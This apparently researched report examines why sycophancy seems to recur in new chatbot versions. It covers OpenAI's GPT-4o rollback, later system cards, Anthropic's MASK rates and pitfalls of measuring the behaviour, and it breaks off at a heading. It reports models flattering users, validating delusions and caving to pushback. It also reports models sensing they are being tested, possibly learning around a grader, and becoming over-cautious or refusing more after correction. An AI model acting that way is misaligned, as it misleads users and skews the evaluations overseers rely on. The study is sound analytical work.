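# Why Sycophancy Returns in New AI Models: What Recurrence Shows About Its Cause

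## What it means for sycophancy to return, and five explanations for it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the user's own interests warrant. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered people and went along with their doubts and impulses. Developers have since announced reductions, but people have again complained of sycophancy or measured it in later versions. Knowing why helps in judging the next announcement, because a fix that leaves training unchanged will probably not last if the cause lies in how developers train chatbots, while there may be nothing to fix if the apparent return comes from an unreliable test.

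Researchers have not settled what counts as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts with what the user signals, from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise or validation, which can leave the judgement unchanged. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That is too narrow here, because much of what users noticed in April 2025 was verbose and misplaced praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, and praise need not contain a false statement.

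In ordinary English, "sycophancy" also implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to ancient Greek and note that its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human agent. The technical sense describes only a pattern in a model's answers, whether or not a company gains from it.

Sycophancy takes at least three forms. Flattery is praise that the work does not merit. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room, and the faulty reply admires the mood without mentioning that the poem ignores the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Deference is movement towards an answer because the user, or someone quoted in the prompt, has stated it. For example, a model that picks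 option C on a bare multiple-choice question picks B when the user adds "I think the answer is B" (wording from Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). Capitulation is giving up an earlier answer under pushback that contains no new evidence. For example, the model has already answered C, the user replies only that this seems wrong and asks whether it is sure, and the model abandons C.

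Agreement is harmless when the user is right, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts it as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false and the model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes what looks like the same research, which four scientists presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. They found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement, and could turn each up or down without much effect on the other two. So a developer can plausibly cut compliments without changing deference or capitulation. A user who then sees the chatbot abandon a correct answer may report that sycophancy is back, although the fix never changed that behaviour.

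### What counts as a return

Sycophancy recurs when it falls, the developer announces the reduction, and it rises again in a later version. If the announced fix did little, the sycophancy persisted rather than recurred, which needs a different explanation.

Whether sycophancy appears to have returned also depends on the baseline. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites independent studies in which newer OpenAI models handled delusional or vulnerable users better than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o was sycophantic enough that a newer version can look good beside it and still be more sycophantic than its immediate predecessor, so the right comparison is with the version that included the fix.

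To count as a return, sycophancy must also reappear in the same product. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to cut excessive flattery on the free and cheapest plans, but didn't change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two people using ChatGPT that week could therefore truthfully report different trends. This may partly explain why Reddit users disagreed in TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, with some finding the chatbot much more restrained and others finding it as bad as ever.

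### How developers make a new version

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely.

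The rating combines several reward signals, each a score for some quality. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, among others. The reward mix is the set of signals in one training run and their weights.

A small invented case shows why the weights matter. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and only two signals exist, quality and approval. A candid reply scores 0.9 on quality and 0.4 on approval; a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average, with weight *w* on quality, then:

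- candid reply: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*)
- flattering reply: 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

The candid reply scores higher when *w* is 0.8 (0.80 to 0.66), but the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.65). The order flips at *w* = 0.625, even though nobody has changed what either signal measures or decided to reward flattery.

Developers repeatedly post-train their models. In the year before May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. Each release can therefore make the model more or less agreeable than the previous version.

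A candidate version must also pass checks before launch. In 2025 these were tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The developer separately writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and can change it without training the model.

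### Four measures that go by the name of a fix

The quickest remedy is to restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours. But the old version may have been flawed too. Engadget reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", while *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's announcement of the rollback, described removing only the previous week's update. A rollback also doesn't change how the next model is trained.

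Editing the system prompt is nearly as fast, and OpenAI did that too, on the Sunday night before the rollback. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-4o's successor, that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does. A system prompt can counteract the tendencies that training produced without removing them, so they are still there if someone later rewrites the prompt.

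Retraining with changed rewards or data goes deeper. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's replies to conversations resembling real traffic for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This changes what training favours, but only by offsetting whatever else rewards sycophancy, so it works only while developers keep the score in training and give it enough weight. In its first response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed another change of reward, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions. That would presumably be a better measure of what people want, but it would still measure their approval.

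The last measure is a release gate, a test or judgement that a version must pass before launch. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. A gate determines which trained versions reach the public but doesn't change the rewards used in training. It can lead to changes indirectly, since staff must alter something when a version fails, but they may alter just enough to pass the test.

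Of these measures, only retraining affects the training incentive, and it may affect only part of it. After a rollback, a prompt edit or a new gate, the incentive that produced the behaviour is as strong in the next training run as it was in the last.

### Five causal claims

The approval incentive is the most general explanation. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and developers train models on those preferences, so each new round of training pushes the model towards agreement again. *PARROT* (2025), a paper that introduces a sycophancy benchmark, summarises the main evidence, which comes from Sharma and colleagues. They found that preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people will like, score answers higher when they match the user's beliefs. On this view, a fix suppresses sycophancy in one version but leaves its cause in place. However,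 Yao and colleagues point out that some base models already agree with users before any training on approval. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist who spoke to the magazine Expansión for *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír y no lo que* (2026), traces the habit to human writing, which is full of people trying to please one another.

The commercial trade-off explanation is that managers know an agreeable chatbot keeps people coming back, and they accept some sycophancy in exchange for higher usage. Kris Mayes, the attorney general of Arizona, made an accusation of this type in a lawsuit of 14 October 2026. According to Tom's Guide, she alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT extremely compliant in order to keep users, including minors, on the platform. However, Cortés-Rello told Expansión that there is no evidence of models built specifically to hook their users. This explanation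 assumes more than the approval incentive does, because it requires that people knew about the effect and chose it.

A third possible explanation is that evaluation priorities changed, which weakened the checks that would have caught sycophancy. Staff may have turned to other risks, a test may have covered only last year's form of the behaviour, or the standard may have changed. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 dropped most of the detailed rules on style and asked for a tone that adapts to each person's preferences. If testers grade against that document, some replies that would have failed in 2025 might now pass. If this explanation is right, the earlier checks would have stopped the same model from being released.

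A changed reward mix would work as in the business-plan example. A developer adds a signal, drops one or shifts the weights, usually for an unrelated reason, and the signal that had been limiting sycophancy no longer outweighs the rest. OpenAI's early account of the April 2025 update was of this kind. The new signal need not be user approval. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes an April 2026 study in *Nature* of five models trained to sound warmer. They did worse on medical knowledge, among other tasks, and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. The approval incentive is always present, so it can explain why sycophancy remains a risk, but something has to change for sycophancy to rise in one version and not in the version before.

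Under the measurement noise explanation, test scores or complaints rise even though the model has not become more sycophantic. Test results vary by chance, and OpenAI attributed several small differences between GPT-5 and its predecessors on other safety tests to "natural noise". Batzner and colleagues counted five distinct ways in which researchers measure sycophancy, and found that current research does not check any of them against human perception. A change in what people talk about can also raise the measured rate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations it judged but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Suppose that a tenth of conversations concern a topic with a 38% rate and the rest have a 6% rate. If the topic's share doubles, the overall rate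 rises from 9.2% to 12.4%, an increase of about a third, even though the model is the same.

### When an explanation names the cause

These explanations can overlap because they partly answer different questions. The approval incentive and the reward mix explain why the model learned the behaviour, the commercial trade-off explains why the company accepted it, and evaluation priorities explain why nobody stopped it. The noise explanation addresses whether sycophancy rose at all. OpenAI's longer account of the GPT-4o update likewise separately discussed the training fault, the gap in testing and the decision to launch. All five can apply to one episode, and one can lead to another, as when a company adds a user-approval signal because it wants higher usage. Noise excludes the others only if it accounts for the whole apparent rise.

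Listing every factor present at the time would therefore do little to identify the cause. By a stricter standard, a factor caused a return if changing it alone would have prevented the return. For the reward mix, the test is whether the same model would have stayed at the lower level of sycophancy with the old reward weights and everything else unchanged. For evaluation priorities, the test is whether the earlier checks would have kept this version from launching. Launch checks count as a cause even though they don't change the model's training, because a return happens in released versions. For the commercial trade-off, the test is whether a company with the same model and test results, but no interest in usage figures, would still have released it.

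More than one factor can count as a cause. If a new signal made the model sycophantic and a missing test let it through, both are causes, because reversing either would have prevented the return. The approval incentive will often count too, as oxygen does for a fire, but it doesn't explain on its own why sycophancy returned when it did. A factor is only a contributor if reversing it would have made the rise smaller without preventing it.

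The standard has a known weakness when causes are redundant. Suppose a developer halves the weight on quality and also drops the sycophancy score from the rewards, and either change alone would have brought sycophancy back. Undoing only one leaves the sycophancy in place, so neither change meets the standard alone, even though together they caused the return. The two changes then have to count as one factor. To identify such a case, someone would have to retrain the model with each change reversed separately and then with both reversed, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model.

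## The record of releases: where sycophancy fell and where it came back

Even without such retraining experiments, outsiders can compare the documents developers publish with each version. System cards report safety tests, and release notes describe what changed. These documents can show a return of sycophancy only if the developer ran the same sycophancy test on the older and newer models and published both results.

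### OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6

OpenAI published no sycophancy figure with the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. The company later wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that its tests on fixed prompts "generally looked good" and that the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI published a figure for GPT-4o in August 2025, in the system card for the model's successor.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. It tested both, along with GPT-4o, on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.145 may not mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic. It also gave no score for o3, which the reasoning model replaced, so these figures don't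 show whether OpenAI's reasoning models had become less sycophantic.

OpenAI also ran early A/B tests of the fast model. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is OpenAI's best published evidence that sycophancy fell, because it comes from real conversations. But the company called the measurement preliminary and published only the relative fall. A 69% fall could be from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. Without the starting rate, outsiders who measure a later model can't tell whether its rate has risen back towards GPT-4o's.

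OpenAI also did not state whether the same grader scored these tests and supplied GPT-5's sycophancy reward in training. If it did, part of the gain may only show that the model learned to avoid what that grader penalizes.

There is less evidence after that. Later in August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI also expected the model to use phrases like "good question" more often, so the tests presumably didn't count such phrases as flattery, although some users would.

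OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* covers an update of 3 October 2025 aimed at users in distress. The company reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, but this figure measures a related problem, not the rate of sycophancy. GPT-5.1 was released on 12 November. In Vice's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025), a reviewer who uses chatbots for work gave his first impression that it was more casual without being sycophantic.

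By the following summer, at least one card no longer reported a sycophancy score to compare with the earlier 0.145 and 0.052. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new default models for ChatGPT. Its safety section covers disallowed content, teenage users, images, mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but gives no result for sycophancy.

GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan got a version called GPT-6 Luna the next day. OpenAI updated Luna on 29 October to reduce flattery, and the update also made its answers shorter. But Infobae (2026), citing the specialist site Mixed, noted that the announcement included no sample conversations and no comparative result on flattery.

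### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic makes several classes of Claude models, and Opus and Mythos are more capable than Sonnet. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, measures sycophancy in two ways that roughly match the forms users encounter.

The first is an automated audit in which an AI model plays the user, sets the system prompt and invents tool results in about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice. A second model scores every session on several dozen traits. The sycophancy trait covers unprompted excessive praise and validation of bad ideas, so it mostly measures flattery. Another trait covers encouragement of a user's delusions. Sonnet 5 did better on both than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores reflect its choice of scenarios, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

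MASK, a public benchmark, comes closer to measuring deference and capitulation. It establishes what a model believes, has a user or system prompt push against that belief, and counts how often the model contradicts it. Anthropic ran 904 of these prompts and published the rates for seven models together. The rate fell from 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 3.1% for Sonnet 5. It was 9.8% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, then fell to 6.1% for Opus 4.8. But it rose from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 8.6% for Mythos 5.

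Anthropic also measured sycophancy in real use, in its 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. According to the passage that Willison quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

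The classifier gives a single verdict for both flattery and capitulation, so the 38% could be mostly excessive praise or mostly abandoned positions, and each would need different training data to fix. Spirituality is also hard to grade. When a user asks whether a dream carried a message, there is no agreed answer, and a reply that one reader finds respectful may look like capitulation to another. A high rate there is harder to interpret than a high rate on factual questions.

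### The releases in order

The table lists OpenAI's releases by date, followed by the Claude models. The Claude percentages are all MASK rates.

| Date | Release and stated change | Evidence on sycophancy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update: better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data | No rate published; OpenAI withdrew it within days | Willison, quoting OpenAI |
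| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5: training against sycophancy | Offline score from 0.145 to 0.052 (fast model) and 0.040 (reasoning model); 69% and 75% less in live traffic | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, warmer version | No increase in internal tests | The Decoder |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: better handling of distress | 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies, on distress and not sycophancy | OpenAI |
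| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1: more conversational | One reviewer found it casual but not sycophantic | Vice |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions: new default chat models | No score in the safety section | OpenAI |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna update: shorter, less flattering | No comparative result on flattery | Infobae |
| Rates published 30 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | 9.8%, 9.8%, 6.1% | Anthropic |
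| Rates published 30 June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | 4.4%, 8.6% | Anthropic |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5: upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% to 3.1%; lower sycophancy in the audit | Anthropic |

### Sorting the alleged returns

Only Mythos 5 shows a rise on the same test. It contradicted its own belief on about 78 of the 904 MASK prompts, against about 40 for Mythos Preview, a rate Anthropic describes as clearly lower. The difference is real, but it falls short of the definition of recurrence in two respects. Some of the pressure in MASK comes from the system prompt, which the company deploying the model writes, so part of the rise could be obedience to that company rather than agreement with a user. Anthropic also does not trace Mythos Preview's low rate to any particular fix, so it is unclear whether the rise reversed one. The two rates may not be fully comparable either,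 because Mythos 5 was unavailable for testing in the weeks before Sonnet 5's launch and its rate presumably comes from an earlier run.

The guidance study covered a domain that nobody had tested before, so its 25% and 38% rates have no earlier figures for comparison. Claude may have become more sycophantic about spirituality, or it may always have been that way. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 has the same limitation. According to Tom's Guide, the researchers put personal dilemmas to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. That is strong evidence that sycophancy persists across the industry, but the study measured it only once. Readers who remember the reductions announced in 2025 could easily mistake either study for proof of a relapse.

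The evidence that GPT-6 in ChatGPT was sycophantic is all, or nearly all, user complaints. Tom's Guide described a chatbot that opened almost every reply by calling the question excellent. OpenAI's decision to cut flattering language from Luna is stronger evidence than a complaint, because it implies that the company also saw a problem in its own product. But neither the complaints nor the update shows how often the 7 October version flattered users. It might have been more flattering than the GPT-5 of August 2025, about the same, or less flattering but used by people who had grown less tolerant.

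Releases in which sycophancy did not return are easier to overlook because they get less news coverage. The table includes six: GPT-5, its warmer August version, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The evidence for them is uneven. The Claude models have published rates, but the evidence for GPT-5.1 is one reviewer's opinion, and for the warmer GPT-5 it is the developer's own claim. OpenAI's October 2025 and August 2026 releases belong in neither group because their published results don't address sycophancy.

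On MASK, sycophancy held steady or fell with each new release in the Opus and Sonnet classes, so the record doesn't support the idea that it rises with every version. Training could still have rewarded approval in all of these models, with Anthropic's other training outweighing that incentive.

### When the correction goes too far

Training against flattery can make a model cold or discouraging. Anthropic tracks this as the "wet blanket" trait, an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone towards the user. Sonnet 5 scored slightly worse on it than Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic thinks the change may be linked to the fall in sycophancy. People who tried Sonnet 5 inside the company before launch also found it less sycophantic, and cooler and more reserved in personal conversations.

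Sonnet 5 also became more reluctant to answer. On a test of factual recall, it declined 26.6% of the questions, more than any other model in the comparison, and had the lowest share of correct answers, at 46.9%. But it also gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6 (26.5% against 35.0%). These results can't be attributed to the work against sycophancy, because Anthropic had flagged the second half of the training run as unhealthy and suspects that this affected them.

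The GPT-6 Luna update looks more like a decline. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The new version's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions for testing models, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. On a separate mental health test, its score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point on the new figure.

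The HealthBench scores already correct for length, so shorter answers should not account for the published fall of 2.2 points. The average reply shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and a longer answer has more chances to include what the graders look for. Under the method that OpenAI described in August, a reply of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, and the score loses 2.99 points for each additional 500. If OpenAI applied the same rule in October, the older version lost about 8.1 points and the newer one about 5.8, so the raw scores were roughly 58.5 and 54.0. The raw fall would then be about 4.5 points, which the correction reduces to 2.2.

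OpenAI gave users a version of Luna that it described as less flattering and measured as less reliable. The figures don't show that removing flattery made Luna less accurate, because OpenAI changed the length and the tone in the same update and may have made other changes that it didn't list.

Users have also made the opposite complaint about ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* reported that before the GPT-5.3 Instant release in early 2026, users had been saying that conversations felt like therapy sessions. OpenAI responded by cutting moralizing preambles and phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Nobody has shown that this tone came from the effort against sycophancy, though such an effort could produce that kind of tone.

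A sycophancy score alone can't detect over-correction, because a model that disagreed with every user and praised nothing would get a perfect score. If the developer then makes the model warmer to correct this, the next version may look like a relapse even if it has only returned to a sensible middle. Telling the two apart requires a second measure, such as Anthropic's wet-blanket score, published next to the sycophancy score.

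### What a release record cannot show

A clear rise in sycophancy between two versions would not establish its cause, because many things change at once. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI also introduced answers that mix text with visuals and interactive tools, and the model began replying while it was still thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A user who found the chatbot more sycophantic that week could have been reacting to the model or to how its answers were presented.

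Models can also change without being renamed. After 6 August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models, an August version for ordinary chats and a July version for OpenAI's work and coding tools. New versions also replace old ones quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, restyled the model's fast version on 28 May, and had replaced it as the default in ChatGPT by August.

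Some changes never reach the official record. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had said too little. Outsiders learned how the company had edited the system prompt only because someone had extracted the text before and after the change. As Willison documented, the edit replaced an instruction to match the user's vibe with one to avoid ungrounded flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes had not caused the sycophancy, though anyone working from the leaked text alone would probably have blamed it.

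Developers also choose what to publish and when. OpenAI published a sycophancy score for GPT-4o in the document that introduced a better model. It reported the warmer GPT-5's result as no increase in sycophancy, and it gave Luna's factual error rates only in a chart.

Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and republished it with different metrics that seemed to favour Astra. OpenAI told the magazine that it withdrew the post for reasons unrelated to the benchmark figures. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench values because of a misconfigured test and noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. As far as the published notes show, none of these edits concerned sycophancy, but because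 figures can change, anyone comparing versions has to record when they copied the numbers.

Changes to the tests also make it hard to compare releases. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. For example, the August card gives GPT-5.6 Luna a HealthBench score of 53.3. A reader could line that up with 50.4 and 48.2 and see a steady decline over three versions, but only the last two scores come from the same document. Anthropic could not compare Sonnet 5's audit scores with those it had published for Mythos 5, because it had switched to a stronger model to play the user, a change it believes made the sessions more realistic.

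Test results can also differ from behaviour in real use. In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, yet saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on users. With Sonnet 5, the worry is that the model may do better in tests than in real use. It voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of audit sessions, and Anthropic's measurements suggest that it can distinguish fully invented scenarios from real ones. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. But if a model is more candid when it suspects a test, its results would show a fall in sycophancy that users never experience, and their complaints after launch would look like a return.

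## Measurement studies: when an apparent return is noise

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on 200 prompts each, and the old version gives sycophantic answers to 10% of them and the new one to 15%. This apparent relapse could be noise. The standard error of the gap, roughly the error that chance typically produces, is the square root of (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 200, or about 3.3 points. The versions are therefore only 1.5 standard errors apart, and two identical versions would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. With 2,000 prompts each, the same percentages would be about 4.8 standard errors apart, which chance almost never produces.

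Researchers conventionally call the difference between two versions' scores significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time even when the versions are identical. A developer who applies this test to ten unchanged releases has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10) and about a 22% chance of at least one false rise. These figures assume that the ten tests are independent. That assumption fails if the developer compares each release with the one before, because a sycophancy score that is unusually low by chance then affects two comparisons and looks like a fix followed by a return.

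Announcing the best result makes a false return more likely. Suppose a developer tests five candidate versions on 200 prompts each, and all five have a true sycophancy rate of 10%. The lowest score will be about 7.5% on average. If the developer launches that candidate and announces its score, a next version with the same true rate that scores 10% will seem a third more sycophantic. Retesting the winner on new prompts before the announcement would remove most of this error.

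Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how much sycophancy scores vary when a test is repeated. He asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, once neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?", about a cat's name) and once with a tag that reveals the answer the user wants ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). A model's score is the difference in how often it says yes to the two wordings. When he repeated the test on 91 of the models, scores shifted by 4 points on average, seven changed sign, and 22 went from significant to not significant or the reverse. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. Some models may themselves have changed between the two runs, but anyone following a single model could easily have reported a trend that wasn't there.

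Asking the same few questions many times helps less than it seems to, because 20 answers to one question are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if testers take only the model's most likely reply to each question, a model that caves in 20% of its replies would score 0%. By the same logic, a model whose chance of caving on a question rose from 45% to 55% would appear to go from never caving to always caving on that question.

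Running more prompts is a cheap way to reduce sampling error. Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a median cost of three cents per model for simple tests that anyone can rerun on each release. But more prompts don't correct for changes in the test itself.

### Changes in the test that look like changes in the model

Measured sycophancy depends heavily on how the pushback is worded. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. At the two mildest strengths, the early objection named a wrong answer ("I think the answer is B"), while the later one only expressed doubt. When the later objection also named an answer, models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often, depending on the model and test. The difference that SycEval had attributed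 to timing then reversed in three of five comparisons. A developer who rewrote a test script to name an answer could therefore measure a large rise in sycophancy in an unchanged model.

There is also no fixed conversion between scores from the old test script and the new one, because models respond differently to the same kind of pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a bare objection had the smallest effect of any pressure tested on Mistral-7B, at 10.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same objection had a slightly larger effect than a stated opinion (38.6% versus 32.8%).

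The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. Parikh tested three neutral wordings on the same models. When he asked whether Luna was the better choice, 35 models agreed significantly less once the tag was added and 8 agreed more. When the question also listed the other option, the counts were 14 and 12, so the panel looked balanced. When he asked "Should I go with Luna?", 81 models agreed less and none agreed more. Without the tag, the models said yes to the three wordings 48%, 31% and 71% of the time, respectively, so a score that subtracts this baseline changes with the wording.

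Replacing the AI model that grades replies can also raise the measured rate. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared their judge model's grades with one author's on 200 replies and found 81% agreement. The judge marked 14 replies wrong that the author considered correct, and marked 6 correct that the author considered wrong. Such errors matter little if the same judge grades every version. But if the true rate stays at 10% and a new judge also wrongly flags 5% of the sound replies, the measured rate rises to 14.5%.

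The categories used to score responses can also change. Aamir and Bin Adil distinguish a flip, in which the model switches to a wrong answer, from an abandonment, in which it withdraws its answer without giving another. They found that counting both as capitulation can reverse the result of a comparison.

Other prompt changes that look harmless can also affect how often a model caves. Benchmarks usually tell the model how to format its reply so that software can grade it. Gupta and colleagues moved that instruction from the pushback to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model caved 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. The sample was small and the instruction's wording also changed slightly, but the difference between the two models' shifts was significant.

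The language of the prompts also affects the measured rate of sycophancy. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, presented 353 opinions as a friend's view and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 63 in English and 160 in Arabic. Adding Arabic prompts to a test set would therefore raise the measured rate for the same model.

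A test can also become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that nearly every sycophancy score on one older benchmark was at or near 0% and concluded that the test had saturated. If a developer then switches to a harder test and gets 8%, readers may think an earlier fix has failed.

Sometimes the test stays the same but the system being tested is not what the tester assumes. A company may route a request to a fallback model or a variant, so *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) advises recording which model replied. Labels can also change with arithmetic precision. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran identical models with less precise arithmetic, which saves memory, about one label in ten changed. Some of those changes would cancel in an average, but a sycophancy score near a threshold could still cross it.

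Unlike measurement noise, a changed system prompt does change how sycophantic the chatbot is for users. A return with this cause is real, but it would be a mistake to blame the model's training for it.

Memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, complicates comparisons between users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared agreement with and without earlier conversation in the prompt. When the earlier conversation was synthetic, the agreement measure rose by 0.15 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 0.09 for GPT 5.1, and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4. When it came from real users, the measure rose slightly for GPT 5.1, but the rise was not statistically significant. So a person who tests one version on a blank account and the next on an account with a year of history may mistake the effect of the history for a difference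 between the versions.

### How far a claim moves a model, and how firmly it held its answer

A model flips when a user's claim outweighs its preference for its own answer, so a flip rate combines the strength of the claim's influence with the strength of that preference. Yao and colleagues separated them using the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. With natural logarithms:

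- gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the answer the user suggests)
- push = gap before the user's claim − gap after it
- the model flips to the suggested answer only if push ≥ the gap before the claim

The gap measures how firmly the model favors its own answer over the user's, and the push measures how much the user's claim reduces that lead. In an invented example, the model correctly answers C on its own, and the user says "I think the answer is B". The claim has the same push, 0.92, in three successive versions of the model, which divides the odds of C against B by 2.5 each time.

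| Version | C and B before the claim | Gap | Odds of C against B after the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% and 30% | 0.69 | 0.8 to 1 | Flips to B |
| "Fixed" | 90% and 5% | 2.89 | 7.2 to 1 | Keeps C |
| Later | 66% and 30% | 0.79 | 0.88 to 1 | Flips to B |

All three versions gave the user's claim exactly the same weight, but the second was surer of its answer. The flip rate would therefore fall and then rise, as if a fix had worked and then failed. Users would have noticed a real difference, because only the second version kept the right answer, but training had not reduced the model's deference and then restored it.

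A push larger than the gap guarantees that B overtakes C, but the model may still choose a third option that overtakes both. Yao and colleagues found this to be rare. To compare questions with similar gaps, they sorted the questions into five equal groups by gap and compared flips within each group. This method can't measure the push of an objection like "Are you sure?", which names no other option. For capitulation to such objections, they could only count how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

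### One model, several sycophancy scores

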